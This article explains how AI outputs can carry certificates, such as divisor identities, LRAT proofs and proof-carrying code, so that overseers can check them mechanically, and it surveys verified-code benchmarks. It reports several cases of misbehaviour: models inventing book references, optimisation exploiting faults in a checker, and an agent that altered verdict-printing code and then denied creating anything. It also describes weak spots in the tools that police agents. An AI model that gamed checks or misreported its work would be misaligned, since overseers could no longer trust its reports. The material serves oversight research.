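# Designing AI outputs with built-in redundancy so that overseers can check them mechanically

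## What redundancy in an output is, and what it lets a checker do

An AI system's output has built-in redundancy when it contains material beyond the bare answer, related to the answer in a way that someone can test. A model that reports a total can also list the items behind it. A model that summarises a contract can quote the clauses it relied on, word for word, and a model that proves a theorem can write the proof in a language that a program can check line by line. The extra material is for the overseer, meaning the person, program or weaker model that has to decide whether to rely on the output, often without the time or skill to redo the work.

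Redundancy is useful because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. The completed grid happens to contain everything needed to check it. Many answers do not, so an overseer must redo the work or trust the answer.

### A worked example: the greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. It is 21. A reader who receives only the number 21 can confirm that it goes into 1071 (51 times) and into 462 (22 times), but this shows only that 21 is a common divisor. To learn that no larger one exists, the reader has to compute the answer afresh. Euclid's algorithm does so by repeated division, keeping the remainder each time:

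1071 = 2 · 462 + 147  
462 = 3 · 147 + 21  
147 = 7 · 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero is the answer. An extended version of the algorithm also records how each remainder arose. The second line gives 21 = 462 − 3 · 147, the first gives 147 = 1071 − 2 · 462, and putting one into the other yields

21 = 7 · 462 − 3 · 1071.

A reader can check that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 462 and 1071 by dividing both numbers by 21 and confirming that 7 · 462 − 3 · 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21. This identity rules out a larger common divisor because any number that divides both 462 and 1071 must also divide 7 · 462 − 3 · 1071, which is 21, and no number above 21 divides 21. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) prove the general rule in *Certifying Algorithms*: if g divides both a and b, and g = xa + yb for some integers x and y, then g is their greatest common divisor.

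Both parts of the test are necessary. The wrong answer 7 divides both 1071 and 462, but it has no identity, since every sum of multiples of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. The wrong answer 42 has an identity, 42 = 14 · 462 − 6 · 1071, but it does not divide 1071.

The reader does not need to know Euclid's algorithm, why suitable values of x and y always exist, or anything about who produced them. But McConnell and colleagues stress that the reader must understand why the extra numbers prove the answer; a simple checking program is not enough. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes AI systems that write mathematical proofs in similar terms. A "statistical proposer" supplies a candidate proof, and a "deductive verifier" determines whether the proof is valid. The verdict does not depend on whether the model has learned some mathematics or made a lucky guess. However,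 the verifier can judge only the candidates it receives. No program can decide, for every mathematical sentence, whether a proof exists.

### Check digits

The last digit of a book's ISBN is a much weaker form of redundancy. Under the rule in the International ISBN Agency's *ISBN Users' Manual* (2017), the publisher's software multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the products, and picks the final digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. For the manual's own number, 978-92-95055-12-?, the products are 9, 21, 8, 27, 2, 27, 5, 0, 5, 15, 1 and 6, which add up to 126, so the last digit is 4.

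Mistyping a single digit breaks the rule, because it changes the total by an amount that is never a multiple of ten. Swapping two neighbouring digits also breaks it, unless the digits differ by five. For example, swapping the 5 and the 0 in the middle of this number gives 978-92-90555-12-4, which raises the total by ten, so the error goes undetected.

Check digits exist to catch copying errors. The Library of Congress' *Calculating the check digit* gives this purpose for the one in the ISSN, the corresponding number for periodicals. Check digits don't protect against invention, because someone who makes up a book can calculate the digit as easily as a publisher can, and even a guess has a one in ten chance of being right.

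Checking the ISBN digit has nevertheless exposed references invented by AI systems. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, Schindler describes writing a tool to find and repair broken ISBNs in the encyclopedia. The tool found the expected typing errors, but also passages written by language models, which had produced plausible numbers with wrong check digits. Schindler rightly qualified this observation with "for now", since the tool worked because nothing had pushed the models to get the digit right. A model that calculates the digit, either directly or by running a line of code, can get a reference past the tool even though the book may not exist.

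### Three strengths of check

The ISBN digit and the divisor identity differ in what must happen for a false output to pass. Checks fall into three groups based on this requirement.

A false output can pass some checks as easily as a true one. Format is the usual example, because a wrong number fits into the answer box as well as a right one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a format check barely helped in choosing among answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a checker picked one. A perfect checker picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the problems. A checker that looked only at format did so for 21.3%, compared with 20.9% for taking a single answer with no selection. Choosing the most common of the 32 answers, with no checker, gave a correct answer for 45.5%.

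A false output can pass other checks only with extra work. Someone who invents a set of accounts must make the subtotals agree with the total, and a program that does not do its job must still return the right results on the test inputs. The ISBN check digit also belongs in this group, though faking it takes only one sum. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how hard faking is compared with doing the task. Agreement is decent evidence if honest work is the easiest way to produce it, but shows little if adjusting a few figures would be enough.

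Other checks reject every false output, however much effort went into producing it. For example, no integers make 7 or 42 pass the divisor test. A formal proof checked by a proof assistant offers the same guarantee, provided the proof assistant works correctly. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, in which people or models write formal proofs and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The guarantee covers only the statement being checked. The identity for 21 confirms that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, but not that those were the right two numbers to ask about.

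### Accidental errors and outputs selected to pass

Reliability engineers and security engineers have long treated error differently. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with "Satan's computer" (a phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham), where an intelligent opponent makes things go wrong in the worst way at the worst moment. The checksums that networks attach to messages are meant for random errors. They catch nearly all damage from noise on the line, but a person who deliberately alters a message can replace the checksum with a recomputed one.

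An AI output can end up in the harder situation without any malice if somebody selects outputs for passing the check. A developer may sample a hundred answers and keep the first that the checker accepts, or may train a model by rewarding accepted answers. Both procedures favour whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers that it accepts by mistake.

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a share α of a model's answers to some problem are right, and the checker accepts all of those, but also accepts a share ε of the wrong ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as

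(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Suppose ε is one in ten, the rate at which a random digit passes the ISBN test. If the model is right half the time, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right once in a hundred attempts, about 91% are wrong, even with the same checker. An answer that passes is therefore more likely to be wrong when the problem is harder and more attempts have failed before it.

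*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that repeated sampling does not change the checker's probability of accepting a wrong answer, which limits accuracy however much computation is used. With a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The formula also treats ε as fixed, but the real rate can be higher when a model is optimised to pass the check. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that each fault in a checker lets through a recognisable family of wrong answers rather than a random selection, and that a procedure that optimises for acceptance converges on that family. *Maestro Order* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several models, therefore recommends estimating a checker's false-acceptance rate repeatedly while it is in use, instead of relying on a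 figure from a benign test set. This problem doesn't arise when a check's error rate follows from the specification alone, because the rate is then the same however the candidate was produced. If ε is zero, the formula gives zero for any model with a nonzero chance of being right, and an accepted answer is correct even if the model made a million attempts.

### Terms

A *checker* is a program, weaker model, or person that tests an output and accepts or rejects it. A *certificate*, or *witness*, is extra data supplied with an answer that lets a simple checker establish that the answer is right. The numbers 7 and −3 are a certificate for 21. An ISBN's last digit is redundant but is not a certificate, because a correct digit does not establish that the number belongs to a book.

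A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output, or does so only with a stated small probability. It is *complete* if it always accepts a right output that comes with a proper certificate. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

When the checker is itself a language model, neither property holds exactly, and the designer has to decide which error to tolerate. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, describes a system in which two trained versions of the model each judge every proof eight times. A false acceptance ends the search with an invalid proof, while a false rejection only delays it, so the designers required all 16 judgments to be favourable. Accepting proofs with 14 favourable judgments raised the false-acceptance rate from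 about 1% to 17% and added one incorrect proof for each additional correct one.

Agreement among judges helps only if they make mistakes on different items. In the same experiments, one version alone wrongly accepted eight proofs. The second version rejected six of those eight, while a third would have rejected only two. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the corresponding result for majority votes: if a checker accepts most wrong answers most of the time, taking the majority verdict of repeated runs makes false acceptance more common.

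A *specification* states precisely what an output must satisfy, and a check can be no better than its specification. In *Automation and Validation*, the applied mathematician John D. Cook describes collision-avoidance software he examined while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its developers had formally verified it, but only for cases such as two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. Cook thinks proving the wrong thing is far more likely than a failure of the proof assistant.

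The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a passed check to establish the claim being checked, including the checker, the compiler that translated it and the specification. Even a short checker can be wrong. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) discusses a checker for the problem of pairing off as many members of a group as possible, as a dating service might, with nobody in two pairs. An earlier published version, a few lines long, didn't test whether anybody was in two pairs. Alkassar and colleagues then proved formally that their corrected checker performs the tests it should, that passing these tests implies the mathematical claim, and that the data in the computer's memory correspond to the objects the claim is about. The program that found the pairs stays outside the trusted base. This is the main attraction of certificates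 for AI, because a language model would be extremely hard to prove correct.

The *verification burden* is the work an overseer must still do before relying on an output. For the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, redundancy reduces this work from a fresh computation to two divisions and a sum, plus a quick check that these were the intended numbers. A program can do the arithmetic, but someone must still judge whether the specification is right, and on a large task that judgment may be most of the burden.

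### History

People checked calculations with redundancy long before computers. McConnell and colleagues trace the practice to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra describes a partial check for multiplication. Error-detecting codes made it routine. In 1954 Hans Peter Luhn of IBM devised the check-digit formula now used on credit cards, and in 1961 W. Wesley Peterson proposed cyclic codes for network messages. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Blum and Kannan moved from checking copied data to checking computed answers. Their checkers test whether a program is right on one particular input, and can run the same program on other inputs to do so. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that their software library, LEDA, had declared impossible to draw without crossing lines, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The bug led them to conclude that a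 program should also output a certificate, meaning evidence that lets the user easily check its answer. By Mehlhorn's account they made this the library's design principle in 1995, and the name "certifying algorithm" followed in 2003. George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) required the untrusted supplier of a program to attach a proof that the program was safe to run. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI agents. An agent would submit each action with a certificate that the action complies with a published policy, and a verifier could check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

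## Answers that come with a certificate

A certifying algorithm outputs a certificate along with every answer. McConnell and colleagues call the input x, the output y, and the certificate, or witness, w. A *witness predicate* W(x, y, w) is a true-or-false test on all three, and the checker is the program that computes it. For the greatest common divisor, w is the pair of multipliers, and W is true if y divides both numbers and the two multiples add up to y.

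Whenever W(x, y, w) is true, y must be a correct output for x. McConnell and colleagues also require that W be trivial to compute and that there be a simple proof that y is correct whenever W is true. They deliberately leave both requirements informal.

Each demand rules out a useless kind of certificate. A program could offer a full record of its own computation as w. That record is easy to check, but proving that a valid record implies a correct answer amounts to proving the whole program correct. Or a designer could define W(x, y, w) as "y is correct". This needs no justification, but computing W means solving the original problem. Adding a formal proof of the program to the record of its run gives a legitimate certificate, so any deterministic program that has such a proof can be made certifying with little extra running time. McConnell and colleagues concede that this is not a practical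 method, since people want certificates mainly where proving the program correct is infeasible.

When a question has a small, fixed set of possible answers, checking an answer can be easier than solving the question only if the answer comes with extra data. Suppose a program could quickly check a bare "yes" or "no". Anyone could then solve the question quickly by running the program on both answers and seeing which one it accepts.

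### A graph example

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody sits with an enemy. We can represent this as a graph, with a point for each guest and a line between each pair of enemies. The host needs a two-colouring, which colours each point red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one.

If a two-colouring exists, the colouring itself is the certificate, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every line have different colours. If none exists, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. For example, Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve might form a loop in which each is an enemy of the next and Eve is an enemy of Ann. If Ann is red, then Ben must be green, Cal red, Dee green and Eve red, but Eve and Ann are enemies and need different colours. The checker confirms that the loop closes, that it has an odd number of lines and that all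 its lines are in the graph.

An ordinary colouring algorithm needs only a small change to find the loop. As it colours outward from a starting point, it records which neighbour gave each point its colour. If two enemies get the same colour, the algorithm follows the records back from both until the paths meet. The two paths and the line between the enemies form an odd loop. As with the divisor identity, the user doesn't need to know why such a loop always exists when a two-colouring doesn't.

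### What a verdict establishes

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) explains what each verdict establishes. If the checker accepts, the answer y is correct, provided that x was a legitimate input. If it rejects, either x was not legitimate or the certificate w does not prove y, so y may still be correct.

Checking the condition on the input can take a lot of computation. For example, a search program can show that 17 is missing from a sorted list by returning two neighbouring entries, 15 and 20. This proves the claim only if the list is sorted, and confirming that would mean reading the whole list, which the search was meant to avoid.

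A checker must also compare the output with the original input. A sorting program's output can be in order even if the program has dropped some of the entries. The LEDA software library's checker for the pairing problem described earlier omitted part of this comparison. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that the checker never tested whether the proposed pairs were edges of the input graph, and that researchers noticed this only when they tried to verify the checker formally.

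Checkers are usually much shorter than the programs they check. LEDA's pairing module has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The module that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130 in total. Producing the certificate adds negligible running time for two-colouring, but it makes the crossing-lines test take two to ten times as long.

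### "Satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable"

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false and determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. If the solver reports "satisfiable", it can output the values it found, and anyone can substitute them into the clauses to check the answer.

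The answer "unsatisfiable" means that every choice of values fails, so no single choice can prove it. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ choices, far too many to list. Yet "unsatisfiable" is often the answer that matters. If a security analysis expresses "an attacker can get in" as a formula, "unsatisfiable" means that no attack path exists.

A solver can back up this answer with a proof in a format called LRAT (linear resolution asymmetric tautology). Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

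1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each step of the proof adds a clause and a hint that lists, in order, the earlier clauses needed to confirm it. The checker assumes the new clause is false and follows the hint to a contradiction.

Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true.

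Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. An empty clause contains no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. Deriving it shows that the original clauses contradict each other. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then requires y to be true, and clause 4 fails because it requires x or y to be false.

The checker never searches, which keeps it small enough to verify formally. Proofs in the related DRAT format lack the hints, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. LRAT proofs can be very long, however. The largest in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

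### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into queries for the solver z3 and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. A bug in z3 can therefore lead Verus to accept a faulty program, and training an AI agent to get programs past Verus would reward it for exploiting such bugs.

Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build checkers so that z3 no longer has to be trusted. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and modified z3 to output certificates. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but read none of the code or proofs. For each certificate format, agents first defined the checking rules in Isabelle and proved that an accepted certificate implies the claim. Isabelle then generated a slow reference checker from these definitions. Other agents wrote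 a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. Only the format for queries about fixed-width binary numbers had no second checker.

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. Of these, 3,533 came from verifying the three fast checkers themselves. Certifying those queries matters because the checkers would otherwise depend on z3, the program they are meant to check. The other 17 packages were small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. Philipp accepts that the result shows only that the certificate format covers the code it was built for.

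The agents did the same for clingo, a solver for answer-set programming. The user describes a problem as rules, and the solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. A proof is needed when the answer is that no such set exists or that a given set is the best one. Of 16,015 runs, 322 used unsupported options, so clingo did not output a proof. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

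Certifying the Verus queries took about as long as Verus had needed in the first place, though the ratio varied widely between packages:

| Package | Queries | Verus alone (seconds) | Certification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75.0 | 544.9 |
| Checker for z3's certificates | 1,394 | 1,290.9 | 743.2 |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 17.7 | 31.6 |
| 17 examples | 193 | 21.1 | 25.6 |
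| Total | 3,726 | 1,404.7 | 1,345.3 |

Philipp measured these times on one laptop that was also doing other work, so they are rough. Producing proofs raised clingo's running time by about 16%. The verified LRAT checker was as fast as the best unverified one on a single processor thread.

A certified query may still not express the intended question, so the agents also built a validator for the last step of Verus's translation. Its specification failed four of six independent reviews, though the validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a false query that the system reported as both validated and certified, because two parts of the system interpreted the same symbol differently.

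#### Defects in existing tools

Testing against the new checkers and other independent references exposed errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. The proof checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it reads −010 as −8 and can accept a "proof" that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. A companion program accepts an empty clause with no hint. With its default settings, z3 gave wrong answers to some questions about finite sets, and clasp, the search engine inside clingo, reported that a problem with two solutions had none. None of these errors affected the queries that Philipp had certified.

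The solver Sundance has a different weakness. It ignores commands that withdraw a temporary assumption, so it can report a contradiction between an assumption already withdrawn and a later one. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepts the proof, which is valid but for a different problem. Like a sorting checker that never reads the original list, the LRAT checker could compare the proof only with the solver's own version of the problem. The checkers for z3's certificates avoid this by reading the original input themselves.

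#### What remains trusted

The system keeps a list of its trusted base. The main items are:

- the Isabelle kernel and code generator, and the compilers
- Verus's standard library and the earlier stages of its translation
- the parsers that read input files
- the program that expands answer-set rules before clingo solves them
- the routines that print the verdict
- the tools that police the agents
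- the specifications, and the copies of them written for Verus

The specifications and their copies come to about 5,100 lines, against roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. The human reviewer therefore has much less to read, but some of the other items are weak. Philipp knows of three bugs in the earlier stages of Verus that let it accept a false claim. Certification does not catch them, because the query sent to z3 is already wrong and z3 answers it correctly. No human read the parsers, and when 18 errors were planted in one of them during a review, the agents' original tests missed 15.

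#### The seeded-defect test

Philipp also tested whether a dishonest agent could get a false result through. Philipp first planned to let AI agents attack the system freely, but the models' safety guardrails blocked or halted this. Before the halt, one agent had altered the code that prints the verdict, but it stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted defects.

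The verified checkers rejected all five false LRAT certificates, and the translation validator stopped all 39 attacks on it. The tools that enforce rules on the agents did much worse, letting through 14 of the 17 defects aimed at them. Write protection on the specifications blocked only some ways of changing a file. The scanner for unproved assumptions missed two ways of hiding them, and nothing detected tests that could never fail. A change to the unverified printing routine could make it report success for a rejected proof. Philipp also found that no rule required the translation validator to run.

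After repairs, the system stopped every defect on the list, but this doesn't show that it would stop new ones. The policing tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. The specification requires only that accepted proofs be sound, so a checker could satisfy it while secretly rejecting certain valid proofs. Only a human reading the specification could notice this gap.

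### Models trained to supply the certificate

In Philipp's system, conventional solvers produce the certificates. A neural network can also learn to produce them, as *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) shows with "self-proving" models. The model first answers a question. A checker, which a person has written and proved sound, may then ask the model further questions before accepting or rejecting the answer. In *prover-verifier games*, which a later section covers, the checker is also a trained model.

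The definition combines two kinds of guarantee. V's soundness holds for every question and against every model, however powerful: V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model's own guarantee is only an average. A model is β-self-proving if

Pr[V accepts the model's answer to x] ≥ β,

where x is drawn at random from some range of questions. Such a model must answer correctly at least β − s of the time, because wrong answers can account for at most s of the acceptances. Ordinary test accuracy is also an average, but it gives a user no way to tell whether the answer in hand is one of the wrong ones. V's verdict does.

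Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate recorded exchanges that the verifier V accepted. A developer can get these by running a conventional algorithm that produces certificates, or by starting from a certificate and constructing a question to fit it. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces the ones V accepts. This method needs no recorded exchanges, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so the developer may need to use transcript learning first.

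They tested both methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters, which had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The certificate was the pair of multipliers from the divisor identity, for which s is zero. On 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training data, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid certificate |
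|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, nearly two fifths of the model's answers were correct but lacked a valid certificate. An overseer who relied only on certified answers would have to discard those correct answers. Verifier feedback narrowed the gap between correct and certified answers, but it took about four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

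Showing the model the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm worked much better. The model wrote these steps before the certificate, and a simple program removed them before the output went to V. The models also certified answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples had shown, so they were not just copying the steps. The final version was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the model trained on answers alone, a small loss in exchange for being able to detect every wrong answer.

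Each of these models does one task, and each task needs its own checker with a proof of soundness. Amit and colleagues leave a general model that can satisfy many checkers to future work. A checker for the greatest common divisor is easy to write, but many questions have no known certificate short enough to be practical.

### Which answers have short certificates

Complexity theorists call a certificate short if its length is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, and a check quick if its running time has a similar bound (*polynomial time*). NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. coNP is the corresponding class for "no".

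Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying choice of values is a short certificate. Deciding whether a round trip through a graph can visit every point exactly once is also in NP. Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI system that finds such trips and draws the graph with the trip as its outer ring, so that a person can confirm the answer by eye.

Some questions have short certificates for both answers and so belong to both classes. Two-colouring is one example, and whether a number is prime is another. A divisor other than 1 and itself shows that a number is not prime. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt found a short certificate that a number is prime. For a prime n, it consists of the prime factors of n − 1 and a number a such that aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n, but a raised to the power (n − 1)/q does not, for any prime factor q of n − 1.

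For n = 7, the number a = 3 works. The prime factors of 6 are 2 and 3. When divided by 7, 3⁶ = 729 leaves remainder 1, 3³ = 27 leaves 6, and 3² = 9 leaves 2. These conditions guarantee that the first n − 1 powers of a leave n − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor greater than 1 with n. Those remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to n − 1, so n is prime.

The certificate must also prove that the listed factors are prime. Otherwise someone could "prove" that 85, which is 5 × 17, is prime by taking a = 4 and presenting 84 as 6 × 14. Dividing 4⁸⁴, 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ by 85 leaves remainders of 1, 16 and 16, which pass the test. A full Pratt certificate therefore contains a smaller certificate for each factor, and so on down to 2, but it is still short.

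Nobody knows a proof format that gives every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate. One exists only if NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. Optimisation has the same difficulty. It is easy to check that a delivery route is 900 kilometres long, but there may be no short way to show that every other route is longer. McConnell and colleagues still do not require certifying algorithms to produce short certificates, because long ones have proved useful in practice. LRAT proofs are another example.

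For satisfiability and many similar problems, finding a solution is widely believed to be harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, and whether P differs from NP is an open question. If the two classes were equal, an algorithm could find a satisfying choice of values in polynomial time whenever one exists, so the gap between solving and checking would be much smaller than it now appears.

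Certificates can be useful even without this gap. Two-colouring is in P, and a program can find a colouring in about the time it takes to read the graph. A certificate still helps because the checker is simpler than the solver and easier to trust, which would be true even if P equalled NP.

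## Code and actions that come with a proof

The certificate for a greatest common divisor covers one pair of numbers, but a program must behave properly on every input it could receive, so checking a few of its answers is not enough. The certificate for a program is a general proof about everything the program could do, which a machine can check before the program runs.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this approach for operating systems. Their main example was the packet filter, a short routine that inspects each message arriving from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the system's data there. Existing systems prevented this by interpreting the filter one instruction at a time, inserting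 safety checks into its code, or accepting only programs written in a safe language, all of which made the filter slower.

With proof-carrying code, the operating system (the host) publishes a *safety policy*, and whoever supplies a program (the producer) must prove that the program obeys it. The policy has three parts:

- a precondition, which states what the host guarantees whenever it starts the program
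- the logical rules that a proof may use
- a *verification-condition generator*, a procedure that turns a program into a logical condition that guarantees its safety

The packet-filter policy lets a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All jumps must go forward, so every filter eventually stops.

The generator works from the last instruction back to the first. For each read it adds the condition that the address is readable, and for each write the condition that the address is writable. Where the program can branch, it produces a condition for each path. The resulting *safety predicate* states that all these conditions hold in every starting state that the precondition allows. The producer proves the predicate with the help of a theorem prover and sends the proof with the code. The host then runs the generator on the code it received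 and checks that the proof establishes the resulting predicate. If it does, the code can run without further checks.

Necula and Lee give the example of a seven-instruction program that adds one to a number in a table. A tag beside the number shows whether the user may change it. The precondition guarantees that the program may read both the tag and the number, and may write the number if the tag is not zero. The generator produces three conditions: the number is readable, the tag is readable, and the number is writable if the tag is not zero. All three follow from the precondition. If the program didn't test the tag, the third condition would be that the number is writable whatever the tag, which could not be proved.

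Because the host generates the predicate itself, a producer cannot get an unsafe program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a safer one. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits the predicate or the program is still safe. A digital signature is weaker evidence of safety because it shows only who supplied the code, and a supplier can sign an unsafe program.

The checker took about five pages of C. Necula and Lee measured it on four filters:

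| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | File with code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. Standard interpreted filters ran about ten times slower than the filters with proofs, so the fourth filter's faster running offset its checking time after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the university network where Necula and Lee recorded their data.

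Loops were the main obstacle. A proof about a loop needs an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round. The prover could not find invariants, so Necula and Lee had to write one by hand for a 39-instruction routine. Their policy also covered only safety. A filter that accepted the wrong packets would still have passed, because the policy did not specify which packets to accept.

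### Verification-aware languages

In a verification-aware language such as Dafny or Verus, a programmer can also specify what result the program must produce. The specification is part of the program text. This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
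{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list must not be empty. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no entry is larger than m and some entry equals m. The `invariant` lines apply the same two conditions to the first i entries, which the loop has already processed.

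Dafny checks the method without running it. It must establish four things:

1. The invariants hold before the first round, when m is the first entry and i is 1.
2. If the invariants hold at the start of a round, they still hold at the end.
3. When the loop stops, the invariants imply the postcondition. At that point i equals the length of the list, so "the first i entries" means the whole list.
4. The loop does stop, and the method never reads outside the list.

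The first two points together cover lists of any length. Dafny passes the questions to a solver such as z3, which may be able to certify its answers as described in the previous section. In Lean, a person or model writes the proof and the kernel checks it.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. The invariants in the example are part of the proof. They guide the tool and have no effect when the program runs.

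An overseer needs to read only the first four lines, but also needs a tool that finds or forbids commands such as `assume`, which make Dafny accept a claim without proof. Nothing else in the body can make a wrong method pass, because a false invariant fails the first or second check and one that is too weak fails the third.

Those four lines need careful reading, however. Without the second `ensures`, a method that returned the largest entry plus one would pass. The `requires` line also obliges callers to supply a non-empty list. Dafny enforces this in code it verifies, but unverified code could still call the method with an empty list.

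Specifications are often much longer than this. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of an integer and returns zero if the result is too large to store. The specification defines digit reversal a second time, using numbers of unlimited size, and requires the function to give the same result. In the paper's abridged listings, the specification is longer than the function.

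*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) presents 159 Rust programs averaging 171 lines, with handwritten specifications averaging 87 lines. An overseer who reads only the specification therefore has about half as many lines to read, but they are written in formal mathematics. The overseer must also know how the tool models the program. The translation into Lean replaces floating-point numbers, which computers round, with exact ones, so a proof shows that the algorithm is right, but rounding errors could still spoil its results.

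### How well models write verified code

Models now solve nearly all the tasks in several benchmarks that defeated them as recently as spring 2026.

VERINA consists of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the program and specification for each task and asked for a proof. The agent proved 188 of the programs correct, at an average cost of about six cents each. It proved that the remaining program did not meet its specification, which lacked a necessary precondition. Writing the program as well as the proof is harder. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports a score of 74.6% on this version of VERINA with an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. But Ganguly and colleagues' agent wrote and proved all 77 programs in the AlgoVeri benchmark.

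The Vericoding benchmark supplies only a specification, and the model must write both the code and the proof. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of a subset of 423 Lean tasks when allowed up to 50 attempts or tool requests per task.

VeriContest, published in May 2026, contains 1,007 competition problems with Rust solutions. In the paper's tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the solutions correct at the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem. They translated the programs into Lean, whereas the benchmark uses Verus. The translation does not explain most of the gain, because Opus 5.5 working in Verus proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs on its own.

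Most of the earlier results below come from Li and Wang's comparison of benchmarks. The later DafnyBench score is from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025).

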